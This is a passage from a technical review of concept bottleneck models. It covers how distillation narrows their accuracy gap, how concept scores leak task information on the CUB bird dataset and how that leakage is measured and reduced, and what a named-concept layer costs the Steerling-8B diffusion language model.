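In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) try to close the gap without a second path. They use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Their teacher is an unconstrained linear probe on the same backbone. For a photograph of a husky, the correct label is "husky", but the teacher might give 70% to husky, 25% to malamute and almost nothing to teapot. The concept model learns from both the correct label and the teacher's scores, which reflect how the classes resemble one another. After training, the concept model runs without the teacher.

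Tapli and colleagues also changed the concept encoder. In many recent models, including the label-free one, the encoder and the predictor are both linear. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, so the model can act as a plain linear probe whatever its concepts are called. The team added a simple non-linear function to the encoder to prevent this. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, the change reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%, so the shortcut may explain some of the small accuracy gaps in earlier work.

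Distillation recovered part of the loss:

| Task, with a ResNet-50 backbone | Concept model | Distilled concept model | Opaque teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

The gap fell from 9.0 points to 5.8 on the ImageNet classes, but only from 13.7 to 11.9 on Places365. Tapli and colleagues note that researchers still need to check whether distilled models' concept scores contain hidden information about the answer. This seems a real risk because the teacher's scores can reflect features that no listed concept describes.

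### What moves the gap

More concepts generally mean a smaller gap. When Yang and colleagues allowed only one concept per class, LaBo's average accuracy was 79.0%, 8.4 points below the linear probe. It rose to 83.8% with five per class and 85.7% with 50. But 50 per class means 10,000 concepts for the 200 bird species, where human annotators used 112. Limiting the concepts per class also doesn't keep the whole explanation short. Schrodi and colleagues found that the label-free model on ImageNet used an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for each image. Their own model, which finds its concepts in the network's representation instead of taking them from a list, reached 79.0% on ImageNet with about 21 per image. *AnyBottle* (2026), which also needs no human concept labels, reports matching its opaque teacher on most of six datasets.

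The gap seems to depend more on how well the concepts fit the task than on how fine the classes are. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it grew from 2.4 to 5.0 points for the label-free model and from 11.1 to 18.1 for the post-hoc one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that their 170 general concepts, such as "dog", "snow" and "stripes", weren't enough to separate the finer classes. On CUB, the post-hoc gap is only 2.4 points, even though bird species are finer still. The CUB concepts were attributes chosen to describe birds, and the backbone had already learned to classify the same species.

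The gap also depends on which model scores the concepts. With a ResNet-50 backbone on the 100 ImageNet classes, Tapli and colleagues found that the concept model trailed a linear probe by 5.7 points when SAIL scored the concepts and by 1.2 points when SigLIP did. With a much stronger backbone and SigLIP, the concept model reached 96.1% and the probe 96.6%. The gap in points was smaller, but the relative increase in errors was similar, at about 14% with ResNet-50 and 12% with the stronger backbone.

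The gap also depends on the baseline. Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both took a ResNet-18 bird classifier from the same public collection, but the first group reports 61.2% accuracy for it and the second reports 76.7%. The post-hoc model's 58.8% is 2.4 points below the first figure and 17.9 below the second. Oikarinen and colleagues also compare their model with an unconstrained network whose last layer is equally sparse. On CIFAR-100 the sparse network reached 58.3% and the concept model 65.1%, while on ImageNet the sparse network was 2.4 points ahead. They conclude that the concepts themselves don't reduce accuracy. This comparison fairly separates the effect of the concepts from that of sparsity, but someone who chooses a readable model over an opaque one has to accept the losses from both.

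*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another common baseline, the same model trained on class labels alone. Like the ordinary bird network, that model never learns from the concept labels, so the comparison can understate how much the constraint reduces performance.

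## How much of the reported accuracy passes through the concepts?

An accuracy gap of two or three points seems acceptable if the model really does answer from wing colours and beak shapes. But a "red wing" score can agree with its label and still carry other useful information. Most tests of this use CUB, the collection of bird photographs. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 use CUB, while the next most common dataset appears in 22.

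### Leakage and bypass

Consider again the four equally likely species A to D. Suppose a model has a single concept, "red wing", and gives every bird of a species the same score:

| Species | Red wing | Long beak | "Red wing" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | no | 0.7 |
| C | no | yes | 0.3 |
| D | no | no | 0.1 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, every score gives the correct wing colour, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But the label predictor receives the score itself, so it can learn further cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8 and name all four species correctly, whereas wing colour alone allows at most 50% accuracy.

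Leakage is task information that a concept's score carries and the concept itself does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga separates two forms, writing Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of concept i and Cᵢ for its true value:

- Leakage of the task: I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). True wing colour gives one bit about the species, and the score gives two.
- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). True wing colour gives no information about beak length in these four species, but the score determines it completely.

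Leakage can cause a true correction to make the predictor's answer wrong. For example, a birder who sees a bird of species B might confirm that its wing is red by raising the "red wing" score from 0.7 to 1. If the predictor has learned that scores above 0.8 indicate species A, it will change its answer from B to A.

A bypass is a path that carries information to the answer without going through the concept scores. The side channels of hybrid models are bypasses by design, and the hidden vectors of concept embedding models are less obvious ones. A bypass allows the answer to change while every visible score stays the same. This can't happen when there is only leakage, because the visible scores still determine the answer, even though they don't mean what their names suggest.

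*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. If the tumour-grade score comes to encode clues about spread during training, a clinician who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes those clues.

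### What the bird annotations can support

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where the accuracy on CUB comes from, beginning with the labels. For each photograph in the original dataset, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 attributes it showed. Koh and colleagues later kept 112 of the attributes and replaced the individual records with a majority vote for each species. If workers marked a black wing in most photographs of a species, every photograph of that species gets the label "black wing".

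Voting removes many mistakes, but it also assigns a leg colour to birds whose legs are out of sight and gives the less common sex of a species the plumage of the more common one. The voted labels agree with the individual records on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the records that workers were certain about raises agreement to just 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the vote had removed.

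Each species also has its own pattern of voted labels, so a network that recognises the species by any means can get all 112 labels right, as if from a lookup table. Concept models typically agree with about 95% of the voted labels, and Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model reporting only what is visible would agree with about 82%. The 82% figure is probably somewhat low, since some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes that a good detector would not repeat. Other disagreements involve parts hidden in the image, such as a leg, which no detector could see.

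Next, they trained classifiers to name the species from the individual records, without the photograph. The best of three types, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Published concept models exceed 70% accuracy.

They caution that 37% is a reference, not a ceiling. The records contain errors, and yes-or-no answers omit details such as how red a wing is or how long a beak is. A network that learns from thousands of records can average out the errors and may detect wing colour better than any one worker recorded it. When they trained an ordinary concept model on the individual records and reduced its predictions to yes or no, those predictions still supported 52% accuracy. Better detection could explain the extra 15 points, but so could leaked information about the species. The reference shows only that accuracy above 70% needs an explanation.

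### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Saralajew and colleagues used linear probes to check whether a model's answers bypass its concepts. They froze a trained model, collected its concept scores for every photograph, and trained a new weighted-sum classifier to name the species from those scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, its answers probably depend on something besides the scores.

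| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on yes/no scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Individual | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | Individual | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Concept embedding | Voted | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | Voted | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |

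With individual labels, the concept embedding model is 15.3 points more accurate than the probe trained on its scores. The same kind of probe recovers the model's full accuracy from the hidden vectors, so a weak probe can't explain the gap. About 15 points of the accuracy therefore come from information that the user can't see. The ordinary model has much smaller gaps, which may be partly because its predictor trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe learned from frozen scores.

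The probes also show that the visible scores contain a great deal of information about the species. To find out how it gets there, the team varied the receptive field, the area of the photograph that one of the network's internal numbers depends on. In a standard backbone this area covers most or all of the picture, so a "red wing" score can depend on the head or the background. The team replaced the backbone with BagNets, networks that compute each number from one small square of the image. Each concept's score was its best match over all the squares. They trained these models on the voted concept labels only, without species labels, and then fitted a probe:

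| Area behind each internal number (image 224 pixels wide) | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Restricting the model to 33-pixel squares lowers species accuracy by 29 points, close to the 37% reference. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the standard model's scores comes from outside a local patch. Some of that information is legitimate, because a body shape or wing pattern may not fit in a small square, which is also one reason concept accuracy falls. The backbones may also differ in other ways. The researchers therefore treat the sweep as evidence of a mechanism rather than an exact breakdown of the accuracy.

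Training on the species labels adds more leakage. When the team trained the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species, its concept scores predicted the species more accurately (55%, up from 43%), even though their accuracy on the attributes they are named after fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Small patches don't ensure that a score is based on the right part of the bird either. In the 33-pixel model, the team could trace each score to the square that produced it. With voted labels, which are fixed for each species, head concepts responded most strongly near the head in 80% of cases, but body concepts did so near the body in only 18%. The head is the best clue to the species, so it also predicts the labelled colour of the belly. With individual labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

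In a final test, which can be applied to any model, the team blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.44, which was 0.36 more than when they blurred a random area. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, it was 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet the blur changed that model's species prediction in 19% of cases, and someone comparing the scores before and after would find almost nothing to explain the change.

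The audit covers one dataset and includes no direct test of corrections, but it shows that a score can match its label 95% of the time and still be a poor indicator of what the network detected.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't reveal leakage, because in the four-species example it is perfect. Parisini and colleagues instead compare the information in the learned scores with the information in the true concepts. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

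CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example this is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so the "red wing" score leaks half of all the information needed to name the species. Their interconcept score makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

If the model also had an exact yes-or-no score for "long beak", the first term would be 1/√2 and the second would be 0, giving a leakage of 0.71.

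These scores show differences between models that accuracy doesn't. On a set of computer-generated shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that each predicted every concept and answer correctly. They then replaced all of each model's concept scores with the true values. The first model stayed as accurate as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the second fell 67 points below such a predictor. Across eight test settings, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

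They also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage was greater when training put little weight on the concept labels, and when a concept's representation could hold more than the concept required. Removing concepts from the vocabulary increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a weighted sum as the predictor for a task that a weighted sum can't express increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons, because training then distorts the concept scores to compensate. Choosing a simple predictor for readability may therefore make the concepts harder to interpret.

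Almudévar and colleagues measure leakage by withholding some known attributes from the vocabulary. They then measure how much of the uncertainty about a withheld attribute the model's representation removes, beyond what the listed concepts already reveal. On MPI3D, a collection of images built from a few known factors such as shape and position, a concept embedding model's representation removed 43% of this uncertainty, more than the 35% removed by that of an unconstrained network with no concepts. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the figure was 28%.

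Retraining on shuffled concept labels would give another check without requiring an estimate of mutual information. Shuffling the labels across photographs breaks any link between "red wing" and either wings or species, so any species accuracy above chance must come from leakage or a bypass. Swapping whole lists of attributes between species leaves each species with a unique code but makes the attribute names meaningless, so high accuracy would show that the model needs only the code. Both tests measure how much a design can leak. The original model may leak less, because leakage improves accuracy more when the concepts are useless.

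Measures that compare scores with true labels are only as reliable as those labels. On CUB with voted labels, a "black leg" score based only on the species contains no information beyond its label, so it counts as free of leakage even when the leg isn't visible. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem with artificial data. They generate pictures of robots with nine yes-or-no body parts and choose the rule that determines a robot's type, so researchers know exactly how much accuracy the concepts can support.

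### What it costs to remove leakage

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, which means rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. In the four-species example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, and accuracy falls to the 50% that wing colour allows. On real photographs the loss can be small. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared soft scores with hard ones and found 67.5% against 67.3% on CUB, 69.6% against 68.8% on CIFAR-10, and 39.3% against 38.0% on CIFAR-100. (The CIFAR models used a very small network, hence the low figures.)

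Park's own model keeps hard concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, so that a black crown makes a black throat more likely. It reached 72.4% on CUB, well above the soft model. After a user corrected five concepts, its accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary hard model, because each correction also updates related concepts.

Hard concepts remove only the information in the gradations of a score. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction, which is right in their terms, but 112 yes-or-no values are still more than enough to encode 200 species. The voted labels Park trained on do encode them. In the audit's whole-image model, rounding the scores left species accuracy essentially unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.1%. A hard model on CUB may therefore still recognise the species first and then predict attributes to match.

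Almudévar and colleagues propose a different remedy, an information-bottleneck penalty. During training, they penalise each score for straying from a fixed target that depends only on the concept's true value, such as +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Differences among red-winged birds then count against the model, which pushes I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ), the information in the score beyond the concept, towards zero. A weight sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on five datasets with deliberately incomplete vocabularies, and compared it with models that use hard concepts:

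| Dataset | Unconstrained | Ordinary concept model | Hard concepts (autoregressive) | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 77.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the constraint appears to lower the ordinary concept model's accuracy by 0.1 points. With either remedy for leakage, the drop is about 75 points, so nearly all of the accuracy the ordinary model had kept came from leakage. The listed concepts barely predict the answer on this dataset, and the model succeeded by encoding the answer in the concept scores.

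On the three sets of photographs, the strong penalty reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 4.1 points compared with the ordinary concept model. But it removed far less leakage there than on MPI3D, where leakage fell from 28% to zero by the withheld-attribute measure. By the same measure, leakage fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8% to 2.4% on CUB. Removing all the leakage would probably reduce accuracy further.

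### The case for keeping some leakage

In a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to remove all of it. When the concept vocabulary is incomplete, a model without leakage has to be less accurate, and he expects few people to use it.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation has to split into a part that a correction changes and a residual R that it leaves alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the residuals hold whatever the vocabulary leaves out:

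I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The second, localization, is that the useful information about a concept is in the part that a correction changes. In the four-species example, the "red wing" score would hold only whether the wing is red, and a separate, unlabelled number would hold beak length. Correcting the score would then correct the information about the wing without changing the information about the beak.

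To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the error in the answer when every concept is replaced with its true value. The predictor then has to learn to use correct concepts together with the residual. He tested this on the CUB model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers, which is far more accurate than the model confined to those concepts. Corrections raised this model's accuracy substantially when it was trained with the new term, but had little effect otherwise. Its concept scores were about as good as the confined model's (AUC of 0.937 against 0.939). On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the confined model, almost the same overlap as between two confined models with different random starts (4.5).

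These results show that corrections can work despite leakage. They are weaker evidence that the model reasons like the confined model, because five large weights can match between the two models even when hundreds of small ones add up to more, and because the accuracy advantage must come mainly from information outside the 22 concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga describes the full CUB vocabulary as complete because each species has its own profile of voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues describe it as incomplete because the attributes recorded for a single photograph often don't identify the species. Espinosa Zarlenga's simulated corrections insert the voted labels, so each correction supplies part of the species' profile and can raise accuracy even if the network had inferred belly colour from the head. A birder would enter what the photograph shows, which differs from the voted label in up to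 18% of cases. Neither paper tests how a model with benign leakage responds to those corrections.

Parisini and colleagues found that in concept embedding models trained on CUB, the vector matching a concept's true value carried more information about the species than the concept's other vector. Some of the benefit of a correction may therefore come from selecting the more informative vector, so good performance under correction is not evidence that these models are free of leakage.

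Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete vocabulary, no concept model can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This seems wrong for the confined model. Its answers depend only on its concept scores, so the scores fully explain them, even when they are wrong. The leaky model is right more often, but part of each answer comes from 500 unnamed numbers. That may be acceptable to a birder who wants a good identification and the chance to give hints, but less so to someone looking for hidden shortcuts. Answering from attributes made Koh and colleagues' models less dependent on the background, and unnamed numbers could undo that. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

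### What leakage does to the published gaps

Leakage and bypass make a concept model more accurate without changing the unconstrained network it is compared with. A published accuracy gap is therefore best read as a lower bound on the accuracy lost by answering from the named concepts alone. The difference between the gap and the true loss depends on how much information the named concepts leave out and how freely the concept scores can carry that information.

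For the label-free models and others built on CLIP, the gaps of one to five points could be well below the true loss in accuracy. Their predictors learn from continuous scores, and Parisini and colleagues expect them to leak as other models trained in two stages do. For the CUB models of Koh and colleagues, the 6.5-point gap with independent training is a better estimate than the 2.4-point gap with joint training, because a predictor trained on the labels can't learn to use information hidden in the scores. But that estimate still depends on voted labels. The individual records support 37.5% accuracy, which is 45 points below the ordinary network, but noise in the records makes that gap too large. The accuracy lost by naming a bird only from attributes visible in its photograph is probably between 6.5 and 45 points, and the existing labels are too poor to narrow the range much.

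The knee X-rays are the most reliable of the favourable results, because their vocabulary is nearly complete and leakage has little to add.

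## What does a layer of named concepts cost a language model?

Ten concepts are nearly enough to grade a knee X-ray, but a language model has to predict text on any subject, and no list of named concepts is likely to be complete enough for that. The largest attempt so far to build a layer of named concepts into a language model is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained from scratch with eight billion weights and about 33,000 concepts. The company released the model in February 2026. In a technical report released that June, Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale.

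### How the layer works

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in tokens masked during training, whereas most language models predict the next token. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

At each position, the main network produces a representation h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model uses h directly to score every token that could go there. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

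h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 named concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". Each has a score between 0 and 1 and a direction, which is a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results. The second part, û, works the same way but uses 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position.

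The last step is linear, so the score of any token y is an exact sum:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the list of weights for y, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. When the model answers a question about savings, a reader can work out how much the concept "Investing and Capital Markets" added to the score for "stocks", and what the score would be without it.

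However, the named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual always add up to h, so the last step receives h just as it would in an ordinary model. The layer doesn't limit the model to the named concepts, because the unnamed concepts and the residual can carry anything they miss. If performance falls, the cause must be the layer's extra computation or the way its training changes h.

### How Guide Labs trained it

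To build the vocabulary, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They grouped the tags into clusters, then discarded or merged clusters until about 33,000 concepts remained. A smaller model used these to label the whole training corpus. The team then showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked how well various names fitted. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names that other people had written scored 3.50. But in 17% of responses, people said the words formed no clear concept.

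Training minimises the sum of four losses:

total loss = language loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The language loss penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens. The concept loss penalises wrong scores for named concepts. The labels indicate only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training combines the scores kₜ of its individual tokens:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

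Two tokens that each score 0.5 give 0.75, and a single token with a score near 1 is enough. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what remains of h after the named concepts on the label are subtracted. The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, which discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones.

A named score can still carry extra information, such as gender in a score for "sports". To limit this leakage, training replaces the predicted scores with the true labels, always at first and later half the time. A final stage phases the labels out, because the model won't have them when it is deployed. Training also randomly drops the residual, 10% of the time in the main run and 30% in the final stage, so that the model relies on it less.

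### The scaling study

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of backbone, each with and without the layer. One was an ordinary next-token model and the other a diffusion model like Steerling-8B. The backbones had between about 10 million and 5 billion weights. At each of four compute levels, the team varied the model's size and the amount of text together, to find the lowest loss that amount of compute could buy. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. They then fitted a power law, L = a × C^α, where C is training compute:

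| Backbone | Exponent α without concepts | Exponent α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

At an exponent of −0.060, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 13%. Madsen and colleagues interpret the results as a small offset for each backbone, not a penalty that compounds. Guide Labs had already taken this view in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which called interpretability a "fixed tax".

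An offset that looks small as a loss can be large as compute. Inverting the power law gives the compute-equivalent cost:

k = (loss with concepts / loss without concepts)^(1/0.060)

If the loss is 1% higher, k is 1.01^16.7, or about 1.18, so the model needs 18% more compute to catch up. It needs 2.3 times the compute if the loss is 5% higher, and 4.9 times if the loss is 10% higher.

Madsen and colleagues plot the losses at matched compute but don't list them, so the offset has to be estimated. Their power law for diffusion models with concepts predicts a loss of 2.25 at the compute used for Steerling-8B. Working back from there gives a loss of about 3.63 at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Judging by the scale of their chart, diffusion models without concepts reach roughly 3.3 to 3.4 at that level. If so, the loss with concepts is 7 to 10% higher, and models with concepts would need between 2.5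 and 6 times as much compute to reach the same loss, depending on which of the two diffusion exponents one uses. This estimate is rough, but it casts doubt on describing the offset as "small".

The layer's own arithmetic accounts for little of the offset. According to the formula in the technical report, the layer adds about 52% to the computation per token for a backbone of 85 million weights, 10% for one of 1.5 billion and 3% for Steerling-8B. Most of the offset presumably comes from the additional training losses and from using labels in place of predictions.

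### Is the offset fixed?

The abstract of the technical report describes a study across three orders of magnitude of compute, but the runs behind the power laws cover a factor of only about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Models with and without concepts overlap over only a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these runs, but Guide Labs did not train an otherwise identical eight-billion-weight model without the concepts. A loss of capability that grew slowly with compute could easily go undetected in this design.

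The fitted exponents aren't equal either. On both backbones, loss falls faster with scale when the model has the concept layer, by more than the 90% confidence intervals allow for. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the layer's fixed size, which handicaps the smallest models and so makes the fitted line steeper. That is more likely than the literal reading of the fits, in which the gap is shrinking and the constrained models would eventually overtake the free ones. Correcting for the handicap would flatten the line, but the published fits aren't enough to tell whether it would then be parallel to the free models' line or shallower, in which case the cost would grow with scale.

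A more flexible fit, which includes a floor that the loss can't go below, has similar problems. Its estimated floor for diffusion models is 2.66 without concepts and 1.94 with them, though it is hard to see why the constraint would make text more predictable. The fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. That 4% error is equivalent to about a twofold difference in compute, by the conversion above. Madsen and colleagues present the forecast as a success, and it is much closer than the simple power law's 2.25, but the error is too large to confirm that an offset of a few percent has stayed constant.

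### What the residual and the unnamed concepts do

Removing the residual would force every prediction through the named and unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a model with a backbone of 1.5 billion weights, and its loss was worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The team kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how the penalty would compound in larger models. The scaling study therefore measures the penalty only for a concept layer that predictions can bypass through the residual. The penalty is larger without the residual, and nobody has measured how it changes with model size.

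Two other results from the company seem to conflict with this. In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. However, its training had included running without the residual, and multiple-choice questions may not reveal a moderate loss in fluency. The earlier design that Ismail and colleagues described had no residual, yet its benchmark results nearly matched those of ordinary models. One possible reason for the difference is that the later design compresses the unnamed concepts. This confines û to 256 of the test model's 2,304 dimensions, so more of h ends up in the residual.

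Madsen and colleagues measure how much the model uses its concepts with a figure called concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Steerling-8B's average is 0.876, but this counts û in full, so it isn't the share of a prediction that comes from concepts people can read. The measure also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, although the net score comes entirely from the residual.

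Guide Labs has published no figure for the named concepts alone. If all 160 active concepts contributed equally, the 32 named ones would supply a fifth of the 0.876, or about 0.18. The true figure could be well above or below that. One reason to expect a modest figure is that the named concepts are mostly topics. The concept "Investing and Capital Markets" can make "stocks" more likely, but it does little to help the model choose between "the" and "of", and much of any text consists of such choices.

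The concept contribution rises with scale but may level off below 1. In an August revision, Madsen and colleagues fitted it to model size and amount of text as separate variables. For diffusion models, this fit explains 88% of the variation between runs, compared with 50% for a fit to total compute. The better fit levels off at about 0.86 for diffusion models and 0.90 for next-token models, so the residual would still account for a tenth or more of the total however large the model became.

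Other measures of readability also improved with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect the named concepts more accurately and keep them more separate from the unnamed ones, while more training text mainly improves the match between a concept's name and the tokens the concept promotes. Another language model rated this match at 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B.

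### Benchmarks and setbacks

The technical report compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
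| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B averages about 6 points, or 11%, below the other six models. Guide Labs stresses that it beats models with comparable compute, but this is true only of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, and only because of GSM8K. Steerling-8B's score on that test rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after a final training stage rich in mathematics. LLaDA is the most similar of the six because it is also a diffusion model with eight billion weights. It is 10 points ahead with about twice the compute, though different training data could account for much of that lead.

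Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses came from mistakes in its main training run. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. Madsen and colleagues blame a schedule that masked more and more of the text, until the model had little context left. A follow-up test supports this. Training on a further 10 billion tokens with varied masking raised the MMLU score from 29.8 to 41.6, while the same amount of training with heavy masking lowered it to 28.0. The model did poorly in mathematics and programming because only about a twelfth of the training text covered those subjects.

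Late in the run, the named and unnamed concepts also began to overlap. The team attributes this to the heavy masking and reduced use of true labels. The final stage, 150 billion tokens long, changed the masking, the data and the independence loss. It reduced the overlap by 19% and raised the MMLU score to 46.4.

These masking problems are arguably an indirect consequence of making the model readable. Guide Labs chose a diffusion model partly because a masked token gives a natural baseline for measuring how much each input word matters. The scaling study compares each model only with others on the same backbone, so it doesn't measure anything lost by choosing diffusion.

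### Smaller models for text and proteins

Named concepts look cheaper when a language model only has to sort texts into classes. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) gives results for four datasets, here averaged:

| Backbone | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Concept model | Concept model with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | 96.8% | – | 97.1% |

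The gap with GPT-2 is 3.2 points without the correction and 0.7 points with it. The correction sets a concept's training score to zero unless the concept belongs to the text's true class. This puts part of the answer into the concept labels, much as the majority vote did for the birds, so the smaller gap may partly reflect leakage. The slight lead with Gemma2-2B depends on one dataset where the ordinary Gemma model did worse than the much smaller GPT-2, which suggests a weak baseline.

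Sorting texts by sentiment or news topic is also a far easier test of a concept vocabulary than generating text. A handful of concepts such as "rude staff" may be enough to tell whether a review is negative, but they aren't enough to determine its next word.

Protein language models are closer to the harder case, because they predict the individual building blocks of a sequence. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes models with 24 million to 3 billion weights and reports their perplexity on 10,000 antibodies. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect model and 33 for one that guesses evenly among all the symbols. The concept models performed about as well as models that received extra information about each protein as input, but they often had worse (higher) perplexity than leading open models of similar size. The paper still concludes that there was no significant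 drop in performance. Perplexity depends heavily on model size, and for one unconstrained model, LBSTER, it falls from 8.20 with 24 million weights to 2.97 with 150 million. Comparing models of only roughly similar size could therefore hide a real drop or exaggerate one.

### Outside views of Steerling-8B

Nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have published a test of Steerling-8B's capability or of what its concepts contain. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, but only diagrams its structure. A short forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

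Because the last step is linear, changing a named concept's score changes the token scores by a known amount, which answers the strongest version of this objection. Guide Labs' own steering tests also show an effect on the text. Another language model rated the output from 0 to 2, both for how strongly it expressed a chosen concept and for its quality. The combined rating was 1.15 when the team steered the finished model towards a concept, and 1.16 when the team instead named the concept in a prompt to an earlier version of the model. But steering adds the concept's direction to earlier layers of the network, at a strength the experimenter chooses, so these tests can't show how much the model relies on its named concepts when nobody intervenes.

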